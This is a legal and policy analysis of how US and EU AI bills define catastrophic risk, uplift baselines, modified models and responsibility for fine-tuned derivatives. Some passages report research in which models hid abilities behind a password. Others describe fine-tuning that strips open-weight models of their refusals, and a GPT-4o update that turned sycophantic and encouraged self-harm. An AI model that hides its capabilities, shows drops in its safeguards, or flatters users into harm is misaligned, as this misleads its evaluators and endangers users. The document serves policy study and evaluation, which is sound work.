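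Proving that assistance is expert-level requires comparing the model with a human expert. Specialists could grade its answers or work on the same problems. Unlike a test of uplift, this doesn't require recruiting a group to work without the model, so it is cheaper. But the two tests can give different results. Help of the standard of a good student might raise a novice's chance of success from 2 per cent to 6 per cent without being expert-level, while expert-level advice adds nothing for a team that already knows it. The phrase "expert-level" also doesn't specify which expert to use, and a professor of microbiology may know nothing about weapons.

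"Materially contribute" requires a causal link between the developer's conduct and the harm. Because the Act deals with risks, a regulator could act before any harm occurred, but would have to show a foreseeable and material risk of harm causally linked to that conduct. It is harder to say whether a contribution can be material if the harm would have happened anyway. If two shops each sell an attacker half of the materials for a bomb, both have contributed in the ordinary sense, even if a third shop would have replaced either of them. If courts read the phrase that way, a developer cannot defend itself by pointing to a rival's equally helpful model. That defense might succeed if courts instead read the phrase as Mowshowitz read "materially enabled".

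SB 53 also limits its test of assistance, the "expert-level" requirement, to weapons, whereas SB 1047's comparison covered every harm on its list. If a model steals money on its own or evades its developer's control, it does not matter under the Act whether a person or another program could have done the same. That is reasonable, because uplift is a measure of the help given to a person, and in these cases the model isn't helping anyone.

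The weapons entry in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as proposed in July, refers to "assistance that is not publicly available". Proving this requires a survey of the help that people can already get, but no judgement of its quality. Modest help would satisfy the phrase if nobody else offered it, though the bill also requires a material contribution to the harm. Read literally, the phrase would exclude a chatbot's own assistance once the company opens the chatbot to everyone, because that assistance is then publicly available. The sponsors cannot have wanted that, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) paraphrases the entry as assistance "not otherwise publicly available". Adding "otherwise" solves the problem, but the bill itself does not include the word.

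### Information that is already public

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both exclude risks from information that the public can already get in "a substantially similar form" from a source "other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose model of any size trained on broad data, so the term includes models far below the frontier threshold. The exclusion was added to SB 53 late, in the September 2025 amendments. A California Legislature analysis lists it alongside the narrowing of the bill's definitions.

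A developer relying on the exclusion would have to produce the public source and show that its form was similar enough. This is easy for a paragraph that closely matches an encyclopaedia entry, but harder when a model collects facts from forty technical papers and arranges them into one clear explanation. Every fact is public, but the explanation may not exist anywhere else, and finding and ordering the facts may have been the difficult part. In the final text of SB 1047, the test was instead whether the information was reasonably accessible to "an ordinary person". Information spread across forty specialist papers might fail that test too, if an ordinary person could not find or understand them.

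The exclusion covers only information, and models increasingly provide other kinds of help. For example, a model can look at a user's notes from a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, which a library textbook cannot do. A developer could hardly use the textbook's availability to exclude the risk from such advice, because the advice depends on the user's own situation.

### When the baseline moves

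The words "other than a foundation model" matter because the help available to an attacker changes as developers publish models. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer publishes an open-weight model that raises the novice's chance of success from 2 per cent to 5 per cent, and another company then finishes a model that raises it to 6 per cent. The new model triples the novice's chance compared with a world without AI models, but it adds only one percentage point, or multiplies the chance by 1.2, compared with what the novice can already download. The second comparison makes the new model look much less dangerous only because another developer had already released one.

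The texts differ on which AI models a developer can treat as already available.

| Text | Main wording | AI models that count as already available |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 2024 | "Significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model | Models that the bill did not cover |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | The same, without a covered model that fails to qualify for an exemption | Models that the bill did not cover, and covered models that qualify |
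| SB 1047, final text | "Materially enabled", with an exclusion for public information | Models that the bill did not cover, as sources of information |
| SB 53 | "Expert-level assistance" and "materially contribute", with an exclusion for public information | None, as sources of information |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | "Assistance that is not publicly available" and "materially contribute", with an exclusion for public information | None, as sources of information; unclear for other assistance |

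Under the final text of SB 1047, a developer could have argued that information was already available by citing any model too small or too cheap for the bill to cover. Mowshowitz noted that this included every model that existed at the time. If SB 53 had kept that rule, every later developer could have excluded information that a single open-weight model had already provided. Companies would also have had a reason to wait for someone else to release a model first. SB 53 rules out foundation models as sources, which keeps the baseline closer to what people could find in books, on websites and in ordinary databases.

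The exclusion doesn't fully prevent the baseline from changing. If someone posts a model's answer on a website, a developer could argue that the website is now the source. A developer could also argue, without relying on the exclusion, that its model contributes nothing material because the attacker could use an open-weight model instead. Whether this second argument works depends on how courts resolve the question about the two shops.

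The FRONTIER Act is less consistent. It rules out foundation models as a public source in its exclusion for public information, but not in its weapons entry. A court might infer that the drafters left the words out of the weapons entry deliberately, so that help from an open-weight model counts as publicly available there. Or it might read the provisions together and rule out foundation models in both. The court's reading could determine whether the weapons entry still covers anything after a capable open-weight model appears.

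### Marginal risk and many small steps

There is a good argument for letting the baseline move. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that assessments should focus on marginal risk, which it defines for open-weight models as the added risk from intentional misuse beyond that of closed models or of older technologies such as web search. An assessor following its method identifies the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, presents the evidence for added risk, considers how easily that risk can be defended against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

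The method can support release or count against it. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to software that searches for security flaws and found a low marginal risk, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. They reached that finding in February 2024, when models were much weaker, so it may not hold for today's models. They found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people altered without their consent. Image-editing software had made such pictures possible for years, but people could fine-tune open models to depict a particular person, and anyone could then use the fine-tuned model with little skill.

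They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the method and found six incomplete, meaning that those studies did not by themselves demonstrate an added risk, not that they were wrong. Without a baseline, an assessor may treat a model as dangerous for repeating what any search engine would find. Restricting a model also does harm, such as reducing research and competition, and it does not improve safety if the model adds nothing to an attacker's chances.

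Many small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any single model meeting the standard. Suppose a model counts as hazardous only if it doubles an attacker's chance of success compared with what is already available, and each new model raises that chance by a fifth. Starting from 2 per cent, the chance passes 4 per cent with the fourth model and reaches about 12 per cent with the tenth, a sixfold rise, yet none of the models counts. These figures are invented, but the same can happen with increases of any size below the limit. SB 1047's June text had this problem because exempt models became part of the baseline for later ones. Its safety margin would have caught a model that came close to the limit, but not one that raised the chance by a fifth.

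A defender of marginal risk can correctly reply that blocking the tenth model alone would achieve little, since the chance would still be about 10 per cent. But the chance is already that high because nine earlier assessments used the same reasoning, and if the models are open-weight, nobody can undo those decisions.

A fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any foundation model existed, would catch the fourth model in the example. But it would also catch every later model of similar ability, even one slightly less helpful than those already in circulation, so the standard would no longer distinguish models that make matters worse from those that do not. The idea of marginal risk does not rule out a fixed baseline, since Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with hypothetical situations as well as with the present one. They also say that their method is not a complete guide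 to release decisions, partly because it does not weigh risks against benefits.

The right baseline depends on what the law requires once a model is found to have a hazardous capability. If the model may not be released, the current baseline should matter most, because the main question is how much harm the ban would prevent. If the developer only has to test the model, guard it and publish the results, a fixed baseline makes more sense, because the danger is real whoever created it and a finding that does little good only creates some extra work. SB 53's duties are mostly of this lighter kind, so its rule that foundation models don't count as public sources is easier to defend than it would have been in SB 1047.

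## Why abilities that appear only after modification are counted

Any comparison between a world with a model and a world without it depends on which version of the model the assessor considers. A company may publish a model that refuses dangerous requests and has no internet access, but someone else could alter it to answer every request and search the web for information it lacks. Paragraph (2) of SB 1047's definition dealt with this by counting a capability even if it "would not manifest but for" fine-tuning and other modifications by outside experts trying to demonstrate it.

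### The wording of the clause

The California Legislature's June 2024 text covers post-training modification "by any means" and gives four examples. One is further training, perhaps on a collection of specialist papers. Another is access to tools or data, such as a web browser or a private database. A third is combining the model with other software, such as a program that divides a long task into steps and passes them to the model one at a time. The fourth is removing safeguards, which overlaps with the first because people often remove them through further training.

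The clause is narrower than it may look because it specifies who modifies the model and why. A developer can test for the ability by giving outside experts the weights and asking them to demonstrate it. But the clause sets no budget or deadline for the experts, and the bill limited the amount of extra training only indirectly, through its definition of a derivative model.

Other parts of the June text were more open-ended. The limited duty exemption required a developer to account for modifications by anyone, at any time. The rules on safety protocols required a developer to describe how its tests incorporated modifications by outside experts and, separately, the possibility of modifications in general. The developer also had to address the chance that someone would use the model itself to modify models or create new ones, and to give enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests.

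### The argument for the clause

The case for counting modified models has four steps:

1. A model as released shows only part of what its weights make possible.
2. Modifying a model costs far less than training one.
3. Nobody can recall weights once they have been published or stolen.
4. A test of the released version alone can therefore miss the danger that the law is about.

The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because outsiders can modify a closed model only in the ways its developer allows, unless they steal the weights. The bill nevertheless applied the clause to both kinds of model. A hazardous capability did not by itself prohibit release, though, and the developer of a closed model could still rely on monitoring and access controls to keep the risk reasonable.

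### Abilities that ordinary testing misses

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied the first step by deliberately hiding abilities. They trained capable models to imitate much weaker ones unless the request contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden performance by fine-tuning without the password. Because they had hidden the ability themselves, they knew how much there was to recover, which testers of ordinary models never know.

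The tasks included programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining faults in computer code. When the answer was a long text, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem also recovered hidden performance on others. Poor examples gave worse results however many the researchers used. When the researchers had no good examples but could still recognise a good answer, they could often recover most of the performance through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its better attempts.

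These results support the claim that asking a model questions can badly underestimate its abilities. But they come from small models with artificially hidden abilities, and an ability that is missing for some other reason may be harder to bring out. The experiments also did not cover tools, added software or very large training runs, so they address only part of what SB 1047 meant by modification. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the examples. This is a problem for a clause that relies on experts, who may be unable to demonstrate an ability that no human has.

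Refusals are a more familiar reason why a model performs below its ability. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model that refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests, averaged over several categories of harm. That figure applies only to the version Reflection published. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make the work burdensome.

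### What modification costs

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares modifications by converting their benefits into equivalent amounts of training compute. A modification's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to increase for the unmodified model to reach the modified model's score. If the modified model does as well as an unmodified one trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

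One example is Toolformer, a language model that researchers taught to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took roughly 0.1 per cent of the compute used in its original training.

Most of the modifications surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. The survey cites an estimate of $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, of which 1 per cent would be $500,000 and 0.01 per cent would be $5,000. Some techniques also make a model a hundred times more expensive to run, but the cost to one user is still small.

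Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on other people's published results and ran no experiments themselves. Those results often allowed only a lower bound, and the team had little confidence in any single estimate. A gain on one test doesn't carry over to everything else a model does, and none of their examples measured help with a weapon or an attack on infrastructure. The survey is from 2023, and developers now build many of these improvements into their models before release, which may leave less for an outsider to add.

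Once one skilled person modifies an open-weight model and shares the result, anyone else can download it. That is a reason to count abilities that the experts in SB 1047's clause could bring out, even though those experts are probably more skilled than most people who would misuse a model.

### Copies that stay in circulation

The third step needs little experimental support, since anyone can copy a file. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. After an April 2025 update made the closed model GPT-4o excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm, OpenAI returned to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August, which was being downloaded more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

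The developer of a closed model can correct a mistaken assessment after release, unless someone has stolen the weights. Open-weight models cannot be recalled, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that this puts heavy pressure on developers to get their practices right before release.

### Deliberate attempts to make a model dangerous

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss comes close to the test the clause describes. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried, before the release, to make the larger gpt-oss model as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and who could train the model further but could not train one like it from scratch. They compared the modified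 model with the original, other open-weight models and OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology they also used scores from human experts.

Training a model not to refuse brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its general ability. On one set of long-answer questions about biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer. After modification, it exceeded the experts' score of about 20 per cent. Testing only the original model would therefore have shown no ability.

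Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the model's refusals and letting it use a web browser, which match two of the bill's four examples. Training on biological tasks had less effect. The modified model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training specifically for that task. It scored below o3 on all but one of the internal biology tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The modified gpt-oss usually matched or slightly outperformed other open-weight models.

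Modification made little difference to performance on cyberattack tasks. The original model had never refused those tasks, and browsing rarely helped. The modified model did slightly better on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero without hints. So how much a test of the released version understates a model's abilities depends on the subject and on what limits the model.

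OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts the principle behind the clause, saying that testing an open-weight release should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". However, OpenAI's own staff made the modifications, and the company used the results in its decision to release. SB 1047 called for third-party experts. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, helped run additional biology tests on the modified model but did not modify it.

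Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the maximum capability. Their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the biological material OpenAI had left out of the original training. They also didn't modify the competing open-weight models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. Most of their tests used harmless tasks as substitutes for dangerous ones. The study therefore gives a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve, though the researchers had better resources than most attackers have.

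*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by the AI company Thinking Machines, covers a narrower range of modifications. The company fine-tuned versions of its open-weight Inkling models to comply with harmful requests. These versions provided no new uplift in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks, and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says the purpose of the fine-tuning was to estimate "latent capability with safeguards removed". The test does not show what would happen if someone also trained the models to be better at biology or hacking. Because the comparison was with other open-weight models, the result could mean that Inkling is harmless or that the models already available are harmful too.

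Those models have improved quickly. In November 2026 Reflection published the scores of 13 open-weight models, including Beam, on questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. The models scored between 48.3 and 61 per cent without tools. A score of 31 per cent is better than the median expert's, even though the experts answered questions chosen to match their own field. Answering questions is very different from making a weapon, but the reassuring result for gpt-oss in 2025 is weak evidence about the models people can download now.

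Beam had the highest score of the 13, but SB 1047's clause would probably not have applied to it. The clause counted abilities that appear after modification only in models whose initial training used enough compute. The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and was initially trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the bill's threshold.

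### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

The argument for the clause would be weaker if developers could make dangerous abilities hard to restore. They can try to do this by removing dangerous material from the data used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. Removing text on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses did not affect the models' general abilities. The filtered models scored low on proxy tests for knowledge of biological threats, and still did after adversarial fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens.

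OpenAI had less encouraging results after roughly halving the amount of material from several biology-related datasets when training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. After further training to stop them refusing, the two models performed about equally well in biology. The two findings are compatible, since halving the material leaves plenty to learn from. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data.

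Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best when it removes a whole area of science or engineering. It has been less durable against simple tendencies, such as toxic language, and against some narrow scientific topics. It may also be hard to use against hacking, because attacking a computer system takes much the same knowledge as defending it.

A newer method actively suppresses knowledge during pretraining instead of only leaving material out. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested it on a model with one billion parameters, using medicine as a safe substitute for more dangerous subjects. Matching an unfiltered model's ability to predict medical text then took fine-tuning on more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. The method may work differently on dangerous subjects or on a model the size of Beam, which is about 500 times larger. Even a twentyfold increase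 in the text required would not permanently prevent someone from restoring the knowledge.

Unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge after pretraining, appears less durable. Glarou and Jaggi say that fine-tuning can quickly undo it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that lower test scores after unlearning do not show that a hazardous capability is gone, and recommends testing models both before and after adversarial fine-tuning.

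Given this research, the clause would have encouraged developers to filter training data rather than rely on refusals. If a law applies only to the abilities of the released version, a developer can improve its result by training the model to refuse, which is cheap. Under the clause, refusals that outside experts could remove would not have counted in the developer's favor, but filtering that withstood their efforts would have. Filtering may not stop a model from using dangerous documents that someone supplies later, though, and SB 1047 expressly counted access to data as a modification. An attacker may also choose an unfiltered model of similar ability.

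### Improvements that nobody foresees

A developer can test only the modifications that people know how to make, and methods discovered later can greatly improve a model's abilities. For example, in 2022 researchers described chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks a model to work through a problem step by step. Davidson and colleagues estimate that on many tests it helped as much as a ninefold increase in training compute would have, with no extra training. A developer that finished testing a model in 2021 could hardly have allowed for it. A prompt may not count as a modification under SB 1047, but a developer also can't test a model with agent software that nobody has written yet.

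If read strictly, a duty to account for every future improvement would be impossible to meet, because no developer could honestly rule out that, ten years from now, someone will find a way to make today's model dangerous. Opponents could also argue that such a rule is like banning blank books because someone might write a bomb manual in one.

The blank book comparison leaves out how much of a modified model's ability comes from the original model. If a few thousand dollars of extra training turns a model into a capable weapons assistant, nearly all of that ability came from the original developer. If the extra training costs as much as the original, the person who modified the model has done much of the work, and the bill's limits on derivative models were meant for that case. Under the baseline test, a model trained on weapons manuals still counts only if it makes the harm significantly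 easier to cause than reading the manuals would.

The definition's wording also answers part of the objection. It refers to experts who intend to demonstrate an ability, and the natural way to apply it is to see what such experts can do now. The problem comes mainly from the separate duty to account for possible modifications, although the bill required only reasonable assurance.

Legislators could have limited that duty in at least two ways. They could have counted only modifications that people already knew how to make at the time of the test, which would give a definite answer that an auditor could check. Or they could have also counted methods likely to appear within a fixed period, such as two years. That would require a forecast, but a much easier one than a forecast with no time limit.

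A rule limited to current methods suits closed models better than open-weight ones. When someone discovers a new technique, the developer of a closed model can test it again and restrict it if necessary. With an open-weight model, anyone who has downloaded a copy can apply the technique regardless of what the developer finds. The case for looking two years ahead, or for adding a safety margin to results from current methods, is therefore stronger for open-weight models.

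### What later texts kept

The final version of SB 1047 moved the treatment of abilities that appear only after modification from the definition to the developer's testing duties. SB 53 has no equivalent clause in its definition of catastrophic risk, and neither does the FRONTIER Act as proposed in July 2026.

Both texts mention modification, but mostly by the developer. Under SB 53, the compute used for later fine-tuning counts towards the 10^26 threshold, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The FRONTIER Act has the same rule. It also treats certain changes in how a developer deploys a model as a "substantial modification", and gives releasing the weights and enabling fine-tuning as examples. A company that first offered a model online and later released its weights might therefore have to assess it again. The bill does not explicitly require the new assessment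 to cover what other people could turn the model into.

A regulator might reach that result indirectly. In the U.S. House bill, to "deploy" a model includes making it available for others to modify or combine with other software, and catastrophic risk includes foreseeable risks from deployment. If a developer publishes weights and expects people to remove the model's refusals within days, harm from the modified version is arguably a foreseeable result of publishing. SB 53 defines the two terms in much the same way, so the argument is also available in California. But a regulator would have to win that argument case by case, whereas SB 1047 had settled the question in its definition. The FRONTIER Act could also fill the gap through regulations, because it requires a Commerce Department official to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and independent assessments.

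The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks developers to use state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning techniques that bring out the most a model can do, so that they do not underestimate it. These techniques include fine-tuning, tools and added software. Where a risk involves deliberate misuse, testers should at least match what realistic attackers could do. That gives developers a limit the June clause lacked, since outside experts might achieve things no likely attacker could. For an open-weight model the difference may be small, because attackers have the weights too. According to the European Commission, the code is voluntary and its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models.

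The gpt-oss result illustrates the practical loss under the American texts. One developer could test its model as released, record a score of zero on questions about biological threats, and describe that method accurately in its published framework. Another could remove the refusals from an identical model and find that it outperforms experts. Under the June text, both models would have had the same capability, whichever test their developers used. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess their models, so an outsider may be able to see which test each one used, but it does not expressly require testing with refusals removed.

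## Where the developer's responsibility for modified models ends

A law that covers modified models must specify how much modification the original developer is responsible for. Suppose one company trains a model with 10^26 operations and publishes the weights, and a second company continues the training with ten times as much compute. The second company has done most of the training, so it would be strange to hold the first responsible for the result. But if any modification ended the first company's responsibility, someone could download the weights and train away the refusals with little compute, and nobody would be responsible for the dangerous model. The original developer could say the model was no longer its own, and the extra training would be far too small to place any duties on whoever did it.

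SB 1047 divided responsibility for modified models through its definition of a derivative model. The bill's main duties applied only to developers of covered models that were not derivatives. Those developers had to consider derivatives in advance. Under the California Legislature's June 2024 text, the original developer's safety protocol had to give reasonable assurance that either the developer would not "enable the production of a derivative model with a hazardous capability" or its safeguards would prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

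### The limits in SB 1047

Until June 2024, the bill excluded only "an entirely independently trained" model from its definition of a derivative. Under a literal reading, a model that began from existing weights remained a derivative no matter how much further training it received. In the example above, the first company would have had to account for the second company's model, while the second company would have had no duties. A developer could therefore have avoided the bill by starting from another company's weights. A court might have refused to call a model a derivative when ten-elevenths of its training came later, but the bill set no numerical threshold.

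The amendment of 5 June set a limit on this responsibility. The original developer answered for a fine-tuned model unless the fine-tuning used more than 25 per cent of the compute used to train the original. Above that limit, the result counted as a new model rather than a derivative, and the fine-tuner took on the duties of a developer if the new model was itself a covered model.

The amendment did not specify whether the original training counted when deciding if a fine-tuned model was covered. If only the fine-tuner's own compute counted, a company could use 6 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a model trained with 2 × 10^26, and the result would be neither a derivative nor a covered model. Neither company would then be clearly responsible for it. The June text also excluded "an application developer using sourced models" from its definition of a developer, without limiting how much fine-tuning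 such a company could do.

A percentage threshold also rises with the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, 25 per cent is 1.25 × 10^26. A company could have used more compute to fine-tune that model than it takes to train a new covered model and still had no duties.

The committee version of 18 June replaced the percentage with a fixed figure. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model, and the company that did it became a developer. This closed the gap in the earlier text. Fine-tuning with fewer operations produced a "covered model derivative", and the original developer could not release its model if there was an unreasonable risk that such a derivative would cause or enable a critical harm.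 Other modifications, such as adding tools or software, never transferred responsibility from the original developer, whatever they cost.

The two June limits are equal for an original model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. For a larger model, the fixed figure makes the fine-tuner responsible after less fine-tuning compute. The fixed figure is also easier to apply, because a fine-tuner knows its own compute but may not know the original developer's. From 2027, a state body would have been able to change the figure.

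In August the Legislature added a dollar threshold. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary by a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, anyone who spent less than $10 million on compute to fine-tune a covered model was not a developer and had no obligations. The final text also kept the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, so a fine-tuner became responsible only by passing both. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, as the bill's main thresholds imply, then 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, and the dollar threshold would have made no difference at first. It would have protected fine-tuners if a state agency later lowered the compute threshold, because no agency could change the $10 million figure.

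A company also had to reach the threshold through its own fine-tuning. Calvin explains that an open model may already have gone through an unknown amount of fine-tuning before its release, and adds that common law would stop people from splitting a project to evade the rule. But people who work on open-weight models often build on each other's versions without intending to evade the rule. If ten companies in turn each added $8 million of fine-tuning, the tenth model would have had $80 million of fine-tuning in total, and none of the ten companies would count as a developer.

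Wherever the limit is set, protecting one party puts more of the burden on the other. The $10 million threshold exempted small fine-tuners from the bill, but the original developer still had to consider what someone could do to its model with $9.9 million. Another August change eased that burden by limiting the bill to harms that the developer's model caused or materially enabled. In Calvin's example, the original developer is not responsible if a malicious person could have made an equally dangerous model from scratch just as easily.

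### SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and the European guidelines

SB 53 has no term for a derivative model and sets no point at which the original developer's responsibility ends. It adds the compute used in later fine-tuning to the original training compute. The definitions reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack refer to changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so a company that fine-tunes a model already above 10^26 operations has produced a frontier model, even if it added very little compute.

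It is less clear whether that company is a "frontier developer". The Act reserves the term for a person who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of compute. That could mean only the person's own compute, which would exclude nearly every fine-tuner. It could also mean the model's total compute, since the clause refers to a definition that includes the original training.

Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thinks the statute seems to require counting the total compute, and shows that both readings have awkward results. If the total counts, a company such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning one for customer service. The company might not know this had happened, because Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used. If only the compute used for fine-tuning counts,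 firms building on powerful open-weight models could offer near-frontier capabilities with little oversight.

Curl would count the total but apply the duties only to companies with a substantial business in developing AI. Curl suggests that California's Department of Technology make this change, but the department can only recommend it to the Legislature. Most of the Act's requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so the uncertainty matters mainly for large companies.

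The FRONTIER Act, as proposed in July 2026, counts compute in almost the same way and leaves the same doubt about fine-tuners. But its tiers come closer to Curl's suggestion. A "large frontier developer" must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and have revenue above $50 million. A travel company that fine-tuned a model for customer service would probably fall outside that tier, but it would still have to publish a report on the model if it counted as a frontier developer.

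Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the Act, a developer that makes a "substantial modification" must publish a new report by the time it deploys the modified model. The term covers changes in deployment, such as releasing the weights. It determines when a new report is due and does not limit the original developer's responsibility. The definition is partly circular, since a change is substantial if it requires an assessment of catastrophic risk. The text leaves the criteria to a Commerce Department official, who would have 180 days after enactment to issue them.

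The term "substantial modification" also does not fit in the definition of a frontier model. The definition counts compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other substantial modification", but a change in how a company deploys a model may use no training compute.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one, with a provider's duties under the AI Act, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission calls this criterion indicative, so it is not a strict limit. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead use a third of 10^25 operations, the
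 threshold at which the AI Act presumes a systemic risk. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

### One fine-tuned model under each rule

Suppose one company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and another fine-tunes it with 4 × 10^25, or 20 per cent as many.

| Rule | Limit for this model | Who answers for the result | What else decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, before June 2024 | None | The original developer | Whether the original has an exemption |
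| SB 1047, 5 June 2024 | 5 × 10^25 operations | The original developer | Whether the original cost more than $100 million to train and has no exemption |
| SB 1047, committee version | 3 × 10^25 operations | The fine-tuner | Whether the original cost more than $100 million to train |
| SB 1047, final text | 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million | The fine-tuner | Whether the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, as well as the cost of the original |
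| SB 53 | None | The original developer for its own model; the fine-tuner too, if the total compute counts | Whether each company's revenue exceeds $500 million, for most duties |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | None | As under SB 53 | Each company's revenue and AI spending, for the heavier duties |
| European Commission guidelines | About 6.7 × 10^25 operations | The original developer | Whether the fine-tuner knows or can estimate the original compute |

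Responsibility for this model would have passed from the original developer to the company that fine-tuned it between 5 June and 18 June 2024. At the price the bill implies, the fine-tuning would cost about $40 million, well above the August limit. The price of compute would have to fall by more than three-quarters before the original developer became responsible again.

In Europe, the answer could change if the original developer does not disclose its training compute and the fine-tuner cannot estimate it. The limit then drops to 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and the fine-tuner has used twelve times that amount.

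Under SB 53, both companies may have duties for largely the same model. That seems reasonable when each has contributed to its abilities, and ordinary negligence law can also hold two parties responsible for one injury. Under SB 1047's limits, most of the duties had to fall on one company or the other.

### The dispute over open-weight release

Critics of SB 1047 said it would in effect forbid companies from publishing the weights of capable models. A developer that publishes weights can no longer monitor the model's use or control access to it, so it would first need good grounds for thinking that the model would lack a hazardous capability even after other people modified it.

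Defenders replied that the bill restricted only models found to be hazardous. A developer could publish a model of any size if it qualified for the limited duty exemption, and people who downloaded it could fine-tune it without taking on duties if they stayed within the limit. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed abolishing the exemption, but release would still be lawful unless the risk was unreasonable. The committee described this as a prohibition "only in extreme cases". It also corrected the belief that downloaded models would need a kill switch, since developers only had to be able to shut down the copies they controlled.

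The defenders described the text accurately, but the critics were right that the bill would have made it practically impossible to publish a model that did have a hazardous capability. Such a rule makes sense for weights that nobody can recall. How much it restricts open-weight development depends on how many models it affects. It has little effect if only an occasional model can give serious help with a weapon, but it keeps open-weight models permanently behind closed ones if nearly every frontier model can.

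The compute threshold would have reduced that effect, since the developer of an open-weight model below the threshold, such as Beam, could have published the weights without making any assessment.

The critics' better argument was that a company planning to publish its model would have to spend more than $100 million on training before it could learn whether the results would allow publication. This might have deterred some companies, including some whose models would have been harmless. The August amendments reduced the legal risk by replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and by limiting civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They could not remove the commercial risk of training a model for publication and then having to keep it private.

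### Why compute is a poor measure of modification

Compute limits work best when ability rises roughly in line with training compute. Modified models often don't fit this pattern, because Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning can add a great deal of ability while typically using less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. For the model in the example, 1 per cent is 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifteenth of the committee's limit. The $1 million budget that OpenAI took as a minimum in its gpt-oss study is also well below the $10 million threshold.

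Leaving the original developer responsible for these cheap modifications is often right, since most of the resulting ability was already in its model. But measuring modifications by compute ignores other contributions. A company might spend ten years and $200 million collecting laboratory results, then fine-tune a model on them for $100,000. If those results made the model dangerous, the company would have supplied the decisive part, but it would have been exempt under every version of SB 1047. Conversely, a company that spent $40 million fine-tuning a model to write better Norwegian would have become its developer under the final text, even though it had added nothing dangerous.

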